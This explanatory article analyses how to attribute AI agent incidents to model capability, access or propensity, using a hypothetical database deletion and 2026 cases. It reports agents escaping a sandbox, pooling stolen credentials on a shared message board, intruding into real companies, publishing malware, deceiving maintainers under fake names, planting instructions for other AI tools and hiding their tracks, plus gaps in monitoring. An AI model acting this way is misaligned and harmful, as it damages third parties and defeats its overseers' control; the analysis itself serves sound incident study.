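# Was it the model or its access? Finding the cause of an AI agent incident

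## What is the difference between a new capability and a new affordance?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by using other software, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. When an agent does damage, investigators have to work out what caused it. The agent may run on a newer model that can do more than the old one. Someone may have given it wider access or let it run for longer. Or the new model may be more likely to take a step that the old one could have taken but didn't. These explanations call for different fixes, and telling them apart became a practical problem after the agent incidents of 2026.

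Suppose a furniture retailer uses an agent to tidy customer records overnight. On Monday, its engineers replace the agent's model with its successor. On Wednesday, an administrator who is tired of approving small requests changes the agent's database account from "read and archive" to full control. The following Tuesday night, the agent deletes the orders database. The engineers blame the administrator, who blames the new model. Both changes came before the deletion, so timing alone doesn't show which one caused it.

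The *model* is the trained network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, defines an AI model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs. On its own, a language model produces only text. It becomes an *agent* when software around it, called the *scaffold*, turns the text into actions and feeds the results back for the next step. Many engineers call the scaffold a *harness*, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the software that provides the control loop, executes the tools and manages the turns. The retailer kept its scaffold and changed the model inside it.

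A *capability* is something a model can do when it tries and has suitable tools and time. An *affordance* is a means of acting that an agent's environment provides, such as a tool, a credential, a network route or hours of running time. Monday's change may have given the agent new capabilities, while Wednesday's gave it a new affordance.

Capability and access are not enough to explain an incident. Deleting a database takes one line of code, which the old model could have written. Suppose the engineers restore that model, leave it the account with broad access, and it deletes nothing for a month. It had the ability and the access but still did not delete the database. The missing factor is *propensity*, which is how likely a model is to act in a given way in a given situation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, including risk aversion and "ultracrepidarianism"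 (pronouncing on matters beyond one's knowledge), and found that they led systems with similar capabilities to perform differently in predictable ways. Research on the most serious accidents also considers both capability and propensity. According to *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, losing control of an AI system requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control.

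A *safeguard* is a filter, monitor or approval step outside the model that blocks or reports its actions. If the retailer's scaffold had asked a human before every deletion, the database might have survived regardless of which model or account was used. So the deletion needed a model that could issue the command, an account that allowed it, a model that did issue it, and no safeguard to block it. The account and any safeguards are part of the *set-up*, which also includes the scaffold, the instructions and the task.

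### What a system can do in principle, now, and after a few more steps

The most careful treatment of the distinction is *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues from Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems. The paper starts from the effects AI systems have on the world and works backwards through their causes. The researchers found the term "capability" too coarse for this, so they split it into narrower concepts.

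A system's *absolute capabilities* are all the behaviours it could exhibit "given any hypothetical set of available affordances". A chatbot in storage, not running on any computer, still has the absolute capability to chat. A system's *contextual capabilities* are what it could do with its current affordances. A system with the skill to browse the web but no internet connection has the absolute capability to browse but not the contextual one. *Reachable capabilities* include the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could get for itself from its current situation. In Sharkey and colleagues' example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could use a web browser to find a calculator and add them that way.

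Before Wednesday, deleting the retailer's orders database was among the agent's absolute capabilities but not its contextual ones. The administrator made it a contextual capability without changing the model. In the framework, wider affordances expand what a system can do now and what it can reach, but don't change its absolute capabilities. Training on a fixed body of text does roughly the opposite, because the model's absolute capabilities may grow enormously while all it can do at that moment is predict the next piece of text. A new capability is therefore an addition to the agent's absolute capabilities, while a new affordance lets the agent use some of those it already has.

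If "any" in the definition covers every imaginable tool, the absolute set includes nearly everything a tool could do, and the tool's work is attributed to the model. For example, when GPT-4 adds with a calculator, the calculator does the adding. The practical solution is to compare two models with the same tools, so that the tools contribute equally to both.

Other sources include the conditions in the definition of "capability". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". By that definition, the retailer's agent did gain a capability on Wednesday, because its conditions changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further and counts an agent's tools and credentials as part of its technical capability. *With Great Capabilities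 Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, treats the components and design of an agentic system as affordances, and executing code or altering the agent's permissions as capabilities. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) follows an older usage from computer security, in which a capability is a grant of authority that names a resource, an allowed operation and an expiry date. A memo saying that "the agent received a new capability" might therefore mean that someone retrained the model, connected a tool or issued a token. Readers of incident reports need to know which before they draw any conclusion.

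The separation between capabilities and affordances starts to fail with the reachable set. Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent dimensions, but add that the two may rise together once capabilities are high. They imagine a dangerous system whose only outlet is a terminal on which researchers talk to it. It can do very little at present, but if it is capable enough to talk the researchers into connecting it to the internet, it can reach a great deal. A new model can therefore gain new affordances without an administrator changing any settings.

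### Three ways an agent comes to have access

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a later Apollo publication, calls capability and propensity "intrinsic" factors. Its "extrinsic" factors are the deployment context, the affordances and the *permissions*, meaning what an AI system is authorised to do with its affordances. It illustrates affordances and permissions with a social media site. One agent may be able to open and read the site but lack permission to post, while another may have permission to post but no way to open the site. Affordances and permissions are therefore separate facts about an agent, and an investigator who compares them will find three kinds of access.

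People grant some access on purpose. The retailer's administrator granted the wide database account to reduce approval requests, but the account also included the power to delete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists "excessive tool access", meaning more tools than the task needs, among the factors that can contribute to an incident. It also describes an agent that made unintended changes to a user's computer and left it unusable, through remote access the user had granted for another reason.

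People also leave access open by mistake. Suppose the administrator had never widened the account, but an engineer had long ago saved a master password in a settings file that the agent could read. The agent would have been able to delete the orders database from the day it was deployed, even though nobody had decided to allow that.

The agent can also obtain access for itself during the run. It might use a right to manage accounts to raise its own privileges, which Stix and colleagues describe as a danger of letting a system manage credentials. It might also persuade an employee on the night shift to grant it the wider role. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced future systems could do this with users who do not understand what they are agreeing to.

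These kinds overlap, since an agent that obtains access usually does so through something a person left open. A person left the password in the settings file, but the agent still has to open the file, recognise the password and use it. As in the calculator example, deletion using that password is a reachable capability until the agent has taken those steps. A workable rule is to look at the systems as they were before the agent's first action. If a working route to the database already existed, a person left it open. If the agent first had to change a permission, create an account or persuade someone, the agent obtained the access. The investigator should still record each step, because the steps are evidence about the model.

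An affordance, in the sense that goes back to the psychologist James Gibson, is a relation between a thing and the creature that might use it. *Agent-Exploitation Affordances* (2026) keeps that sense, so a mug affords grasping only to an agent that can grasp that particular mug. *Discoverable Agent Knowledge* (2026) does too, and there the same store of structured data may offer a lot to a medical agent and nothing to a legal one. On this view, the settings file was not an affordance for the old model, which could not use the password, but became one on the Monday when the new model arrived.

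Apollo's sense suits an investigation better, because an engineer can list the files, accounts and network routes open to an agent without knowing anything about the model. But Gibson's sense helps investigators avoid ruling out an opening just because it did no harm for two years. It may still be part of the cause, since the previous models may have been unable to use it.

### When a model counts as able to do something

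People often defend a new model by saying "The old model could have done this too", but checking that claim requires a definition of "could". The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability to do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites this account in explaining what capability evaluations measure.

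Harding and Sharadin say a model "tries" to do something when being directed at that thing best explains its output, which doesn't require the model to have a will. They also offer a test. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would fail this test because it would still answer 57 after the number changed, so its correct answer to 23 + 34 is no evidence that it can add.

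The same test applies to the retailer. The agent may have meant to delete the orders database, or it may have run a clean-up command whose pattern was too broad and happened to match the database. An investigator could rename the database in a copy of the system and see what the agent does. If the agent changes its command to target the new name, it meant to delete the database, which raises a question about propensity. If it runs the same command as before and misses the database, it was trying to do something else and made a mistake. That points to a weakness in ordinary competence, which a more capable model might well not have.

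Harding and Sharadin's full definition requires only that the model reliably succeeds when it tries under *some* set of background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. So one suitable set-up in which the old model succeeds is enough to show that it had the capability, but however many times it fails, another set-up might have worked. Sharkey and colleagues similarly conclude that observing behaviour can show that a system has a capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. They think propensity is even harder to test, because the tester needs a representative sample of all the situations the system might meet. The retailer may therefore need only an afternoon to show that the old model had the capability, but may never be certain that it didn't.

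The philosophical account also explains what safeguards and safety training do. If a content filter catches every harmful output of a certain type, Harding and Sharadin would say that the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability in that deployment, because the filter "masks" it. Training on human feedback, the usual method of teaching models to refuse harmful requests, changes how often the model tries to do something but, for most abilities, not how well it does when it tries.

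They admit that one case is hard. Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed *if* it tried. One fix they consider is to count only actions that are practically available to the model, which for a text model means outputs with a real probability of appearing. An investigator faces the same problem when starting from observed behavior. If a model never deletes anything in ten thousand runs, it may be unable to, or its propensity may be too low to show up in that many runs.

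### Reasoning budgets, memory, prompts, fine-tuning and teams of agents

Several common changes resist sorting, and careful authors put them in different places.

| What changed | Sharkey and colleagues | Harding and Sharadin | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning budget | Prompts for step-by-step reasoning make the system more capable | Step-by-step prompting is a background condition | Contextual factor: limited compute, time or tokens |
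| Memory or document store | Part of the model or system; can change absolute capabilities | Background condition | Contextual factor: information the agent uses |
| System prompt | Part of the system; can change absolute capabilities | Background condition | System factor |
| Fine-tuning | Changes absolute capabilities and propensities | Produces a new model | System factor |
| Several models linked together | The linking program affects affordances; its prompts shape capabilities | A new model, once the linking is complex | System factor: scaffolding |

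Most of the disagreement is about what counts as part of the thing that has the capability. Sharkey and colleagues include the whole system, with its prompts and databases, because those parts can decide whether a system is safe to deploy. Harding and Sharadin include only the mathematical function at the model's core. They regard the choice as largely a convention, and suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. For incidents, this means that if a company always releases a model and a scaffold as a pair, and nobody ever runs one without the other, comparing its releases can't show how much each contributed to the result.

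Ezell and colleagues accept that the distinction between system and context can be unclear, and advise analysts to choose the category that best helps them find a fix. A slightly stricter approach is to record, for every change, where it sits (who can alter it and how) and how it affected ability, conduct or access.

A *reasoning budget* is the amount of text a model may generate while working on a problem, before it answers or acts. The operator sets the budget and can reduce it without changing the model, so a larger budget is an affordance. How much a model gains from a larger budget is a capability. If the retailer also doubled the budget on Monday, it made two changes that day.

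*Memory* is part of the scaffold, but its contents can affect the agent in several ways. A saved manual may give the agent skill, while a saved note with the password file's location gives it access.

A *system prompt* is the set of instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that pasting documentation for hacking software into a system prompt could give a system offensive skills that the model alone did not have. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses system prompts to move a model up and down a seven-point scale of some tendency. One paragraph of instructions might both add a skill and change a tendency. The paragraph is part of the set-up either way, and only an experiment can show which effect mattered.

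*Fine-tuning* means further training of a finished model. It changes the network itself, so the result is a different model, even if the vendor keeps the name. It is harder to tell whether the model learned a new ability. Harding and Sharadin hold that if very little extra training brings out a behaviour, this is indirect evidence that the ability was already there. Sharkey and colleagues cite a technique that drastically improved a language model's performance using between 0.1% and 1% of the computation of its original training. The two claims are compatible, but the second weakens the inference, because it suggests that light fine-tuning alone does not establish that the model can do nothing new.

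When several agents are involved, whether something is a capability or an affordance depends on whose abilities are in question. Suppose the retailer's agent has the narrow account and passes its clean-up list to a second agent, which has the wide one. The second agent is an affordance for the first; Stix and colleagues include the ability to prompt other AI systems among their examples of affordances. But the retailer can treat the pair as one system, which can do what neither agent could do alone. An investigator has to trace each agent's access separately, because each has its own account, and test the capability of the two together.

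## What happened in the incidents of 2026, and how were they first explained?

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and companies during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The organisations were the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. All the agents reached their targets over the internet, but they got internet access in different ways. AISI granted it on purpose, a misconfiguration left it open in Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment to get it.

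Developers run such tests to find out what a new model could do if someone misused it. The agent works in a *sandbox*, a computer that is supposed to be isolated from other systems. Testers usually switch off the *classifiers*, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers in the public product, because a skilled model could get a low score if they kept interrupting it. All three organisations had switched the classifiers off.

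### Access that AISI granted

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a target such as protected data. Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times, with an open internet connection so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

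Most of the 19 came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), the agent began by searching the public code site GitHub for words related to its task and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It then proposed a code change containing malware, wrote to the maintainers under invented names, and hid instructions where other AI coding tools might read them. According to SC Media, 24-year-old Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer about the malware, and the agent used a second account to discredit him. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change.

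AISI found no real-world harm, although the agent briefly had access to an isolated machine on which a suspicious user had opened the code. One agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the 122 runs were not fully independent.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. It says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope.

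Nobody was watching the runs live. On the morning of 28 July, a general security monitor flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour and disclosed the incident on 4 August.

### Access left open in Anthropic's tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

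All three happened in test environments built by a partner company, Irregular. The tasks were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent breaks into a fictional company's computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In its prompt, Anthropic described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the agent could look. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring used in the public product.

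The incident with the most serious impact involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, the agent had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop the attack.

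In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the agent collected and used to gain further access. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that everything was simulated, partly because the year on the machines was 2026.

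In the remaining incident, an unnamed research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the application had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. SecurityWeek reports that further analysis found no other case of comparable severity.

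### Access that OpenAI's agents obtained

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted on its own network and that could fetch packages from outside. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the trouble back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. They didn't need to hack anything to do this, because OpenAI had given all the agents a shared login. But by 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get internet access.

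OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test run that was using the board, but on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline, and responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

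The main test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. On 8 July, agents were online again and had rebuilt the message board in a different way. On 9 July, one of them got past OpenAI's outbound network controls by exploiting another weakness in Artifactory. Several agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

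*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological analysis of the year's incidents, reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. An internal research model, which OpenAI calls IM1, drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part. Some agents read the board and declined to join.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew then that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

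The agents had lightweight, general-purpose system prompts and a task that pushed them towards advanced attacks. OpenAI was not using its production classifiers, the fuller system prompts from its products, the second model that reviews risky actions, or the monitors that read an agent's reasoning.

OpenAI's agents were the only ones that had to get internet access for themselves, but not every agent in the group had to find its own way. An agent that joined on 12 July found a working route and a list of credentials that other agents had posted on the board. In the other two cases, a person supplied the connection, but the agents used it to obtain further access. AISI's agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and Mythos 5 stole credentials in Anthropic's exercise.

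| Case | Model | Access | Instructions | Safeguards | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Mythos 5 (17 actions), GPT-5.6 Sol (2); none by five other models | Internet granted on purpose | No ban on deceiving outsiders; faulty prompt in some runs | Classifiers off; no live monitoring | Cyber range |
| Anthropic, January to July | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, a research model, an early Opus 4.6 | Internet left open by mistake | "Simulation" with no internet; no limits on where to search | Classifiers and monitoring off; safety training kept | Capture-the-flag |
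| OpenAI, July | Mainly IM1; also GPT-5.6 Sol | Package store only; agents broke through to the internet | Generic system prompt; push towards advanced attacks | Classifiers, action review and reasoning monitors off | ExploitGym; no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks |

### What the three organisations said first

OpenAI first explained the incident in terms of capability. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it an unprecedented cyber incident "involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and said the main lesson was that safety and security must keep pace with capabilities. The statement also mentioned the reduced safeguards, and it described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark, a description closer to propensity than to capability.

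By 26 August, the emphasis of the explanation had changed. The technical report calls the incident an outlier, produced by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. A companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists reward hacking (earning a score by a route the designers did not intend) among the patterns of misaligned behaviour behind the attack, and names the missing safeguards as another factor. The description of the main model, IM1, had also changed. It was now "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents.

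Capability clearly mattered, since a model that couldn't find unknown flaws would probably have stayed offline. But capability doesn't explain why the agents went looking for a way out, or why one of them carried on after reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". GPT-5.6 Sol also complicates the July account, because one of its agents reproduced an attack on Hugging Face that an earlier agent had worked out. That shows the public model could carry out the attack once the method existed, but not whether it could have discovered the method itself.

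The word "rare" in the August account is also questionable. OpenAI's own chronology records that on 8 May, during training, an agent tried to break through Artifactory because a spreadsheet task unrelated to hacking contained links it couldn't open. The intrusion into Hugging Face may have needed an unusual combination of circumstances, but the habit of attacking the surrounding software when a task was blocked had appeared two months earlier.

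Anthropic's July post mainly blamed the set-up. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but acknowledged that the two are hard to separate. According to the post, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that there was no internet access, so they "arguably reasonably" assumed that real companies were fake. The post added that Anthropic's models had used access that was already open, while OpenAI's had broken through a barrier, and that Anthropic's newest model had stopped when it realised the target was real.

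This explanation fits the research model best. It fits Opus 4.7 much less well, because that model kept attacking after it came to recognise that the company was real, though in two of the four runs it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 is in between, because its prompt supported the belief in a simulation, but the model had to explain away good evidence to keep that belief. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour "regardless of what it believed". In September, after further experiments, Anthropic revised its view and judged the model's reasoning biased.

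AISI said that the agent had acted to complete its task, but declined to name a single cause. It listed several contributing factors: the agent's persistence, a hard task that faulty prompts sometimes made harder, open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, and the lack of instructions about what was off limits. AISI also checked its records and found that the faulty prompts could not be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agents had everything they needed to solve the task as intended and still went out of scope.

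AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. On this account, a connection that was a tolerable risk with weaker models became dangerous with stronger ones, so the cause would be the combination of the model and its access.

AISI was also unsure how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI's later paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating these people as simulated.

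### Had the agents "gone rogue"?

Newspaper headlines said OpenAI's agent had gone rogue, but experts disagreed about the phrase. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Stokel-Walker (2026) collected several of their views in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the term. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had done so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, accepted the term in a limited sense. He did not think the model had malicious goals of its own, but he thought its behaviour had gone far beyond what OpenAI wanted and that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

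Much of this disagreement is about a word. Woodward denied that the agent had rebelled, but Hobbhahn didn't claim that it had. The substantive question is how much the original request covered. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, published after AISI's disclosure, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued for blaming the people involved: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In her view, talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. She thinks the greater immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

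Mitchell is right that every agent in these cases had a hacking task. But the ExploitGym task was to produce a working attack on a particular piece of test software, and some of OpenAI's agents recognised that breaking into Hugging Face was different. One wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical" and left. That agent would have had nothing to refuse if its task had included the intrusion.

In a related argument about AISI, Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an open connection and the classifiers off attacked real targets. Yet 112 of the 122 runs produced no unsanctioned action, even though they had the same open connection. The set-up made the attacks possible, but it cannot alone explain why they occurred in some runs and not others.

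*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported a milder reading of the OpenAI case. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It had issued its destructive cloud commands in a mode that only simulates them. Forlini added that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating. Carreira's observation is evidence about how careful the agent was. The suggestion about cheating looks weaker since August, when OpenAI published reasoning in which agents discussed whether their actions were allowed.

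Other experts treated the incidents as a serious warning. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of Abundant Security who had worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people had done it for years. In his view, the models had become capable enough to carry a failed test into real systems, and he expected people to look back on the incident as an inflection point. He attributed the new outcome to better models, which is justified only if nothing else in the tests changed. OpenAI had given some ExploitGym agents far larger reasoning budgets than its public products allow, so longer running time could also explain the outcome, unless earlier tests allowed similar budgets.

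Hobbhahn was concerned that similar conduct had appeared at several developers. He said the companies have enormous commercial reasons to prevent it "and they still can't do it", so it probably isn't a quirk of one company's training. That is a reasonable inference, but the developers also share testing habits. Every one of these incidents involved a hacking task with the classifiers off, which could account for some of the resemblance.

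Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought that commentators had lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment. Anthropic and Meta, which disclosed a case of its own, had accidentally connected their tests to the internet, and AISI had done so deliberately. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. Stephen Casper of Harvard also thought that OpenAI's test was neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. Better monitoring would probably have cut the attacks short, but it wouldn't explain why the agents began them, so someone can agree with Martin about the remedy without taking a view on the model.

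The security writer Schneier (2026) calls the conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The label suits both camps because a genie grants the wish, but in a way the wisher would not have chosen.

### Why comparing the cases does not settle the cause

Mythos 5 appears in two of the three cases, and it behaved similarly in both. In Anthropic's exercise it published malicious code on a public registry, and in AISI's it tried to slip malicious code into a public project. The similarity could come from the model, but the tests also had conditions in common. Both asked it to break into a network, and both gave it a route to the internet without classifiers. The tests also differed in several ways at once. Anthropic's prompt ruled out internet access, while AISI provided it. The tasks were different, and only AISI's had the fault that made some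 of them look unsolvable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the internet connection in Anthropic's exercise as a misconfiguration and the one in AISI's as deliberate.

There is a similar pair of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face and went out of scope in one of AISI's runs. In the attack, it had a message board full of other agents' discoveries. In the AISI run, it had an open connection from the start. Because the connection also differed, comparing the two cases can't isolate the effect of the message board.

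Frequencies don't help much either. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about one AISI run in 12, while Anthropic's first search found incidents in six runs out of 141,006. But Anthropic's total consists of runs in which the model *could have* obtained internet access, and its post doesn't give the number that had a working connection. If only a few hundred did, their incident rate would be much closer to AISI's.

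All three organisations had switched off the safeguard classifiers, so there is no run with them on to show what difference they would have made. Anthropic said in its July post that its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. That may well be true, but these incidents can't provide the evidence for it.

Comparisons within a single case are more informative. AISI ran the models it tested on the same two ranges with the same kind of access. Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 therefore had nine affected runs out of 43 (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol had one out of 35 (3%), and the other five models had none out of 44 combined. The difference points towards the model as the cause, although the faulty prompts and the accounts left behind for later agents may have affected some models' runs more than others.

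Anthropic's three models also behaved differently when they saw signs that a target was real, and the newest responded best. Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because each model faced a different exercise and different evidence. A model that stops when it finds an unrelated cloud account might have continued if it had found a company with the right name, as Opus 4.7 did.

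Lemieux and Abouzeid came to a similar view by rating the evidence. They had high confidence that an AI agent carried out the actions in all three cases, but only medium confidence in the stated reasons. They also note that the public record consists of departures that someone noticed and chose to disclose. It contains no documented cases in which an agent had the same opportunity and did not take it, which an investigator would need to learn what made the difference.

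## What does it mean to say that one factor caused the incident?

The retailer's engineers and its administrator could agree on every fact about the deleted orders database and still disagree about what caused the deletion. The agent got its new model and an account with wider access in the same week. "Cause" has several precise meanings, and how much blame each change gets depends on which meaning people use.

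### The but-for test

Courts usually begin with the *but-for test*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that a defendant's act passes this test if the harm would not have happened without it. The wide account passes, because the command would have failed under the old "read and archive" account. If the old model would have left the database alone that night, the new model passes too, and the engineers and the administrator are both right.

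Lawyers are used to this result. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about employees fired for being gay or transgender, the U.S. Supreme Court described the but-for test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. The Court noted, "Often, events have multiple but-for causes." If one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal a turn, both can be but-for causes of the same crash.

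The test identifies causes without ranking them, and they include things nobody would put in an incident report, such as the decision to keep orders in a database at all. In law, a ranking is often unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several people's acts were each necessary for a harm, each person is commonly fully liable for it.

The result also depends on what takes the factor's place. "Without the wide account" could mean with the old account, or with a wide one that needs approval for each deletion. "Without the new model" could mean with the old model or with no agent. The engineers need to name the alternative before they can answer the question, and the obvious choice is what the retailer had before that Monday.

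### When either cause would have been enough

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes *actual causality*, which concerns particular events, from *type causality*, which concerns general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The but-for test is the usual test of actual causality, but it fails when there is a backup cause.

Suppose the agent had the wide account and could also read the settings file with the master password. It deleted the database through the account, but would have used the password if the account had been narrow. Removing either means of access alone would not have prevented the deletion, so the but-for test wrongly implies that neither caused it.

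In Halpern's illustration, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with such cases by writing the situation as a set of equations and asking the but-for question while holding some of the other facts fixed. Halpern's 2015 version lets an investigator hold a fact fixed only at its actual value. In the retailer's case, one such fact is that the agent never logged in with the password. If the engineers hold that fixed and take away the wide account, the database survives, so the account was a cause. No fact they could hold fixed would make the password a cause. The law likewise holds people liable for the cause that produced the harm and not for the one it pre-empted.

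A harder case is one in which two factors are each sufficient and neither is a backup. Suppose the administrator gave the account two roles, each with permission to delete, and the database accepts a command if any role permits it. No log could show that one role enabled the deletion and the other was only a backup. Halpern discusses a forest fire that either a lightning strike or an arsonist's match would have started on its own. Each is a cause under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions, but under the 2015 definition the two together are the cause and each is "part of a cause". The 2015 wording suits an engineer, since removing only one of the two roles would not prevent the deletion.

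The definition is still in dispute. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, formalises a rival definition from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Beckers also requires that the cause make a difference. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses an example where Halpern agrees that his 2015 definition gives the wrong answer. Verdicts also depend on the equations. If the engineers leave out which credential the agent used, the password case looks exactly like the case of the two roles. Investigators can still use the simple but-for test while the dispute continues, because Halpern proves that anything that passes it is a cause under all three versions of his definition.

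### From one deletion to the rate of deletions

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same model may delete a database one night and leave it alone the next. We may therefore be able to give only a probability that the old model would have done the same thing on Tuesday. The retailer's earlier check, in which it reinstated the old model for a month and saw no deletions, was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the old model deletes something it shouldn't on 2% of nights, it still has a 55% chance of getting through 30 nights without an incident.

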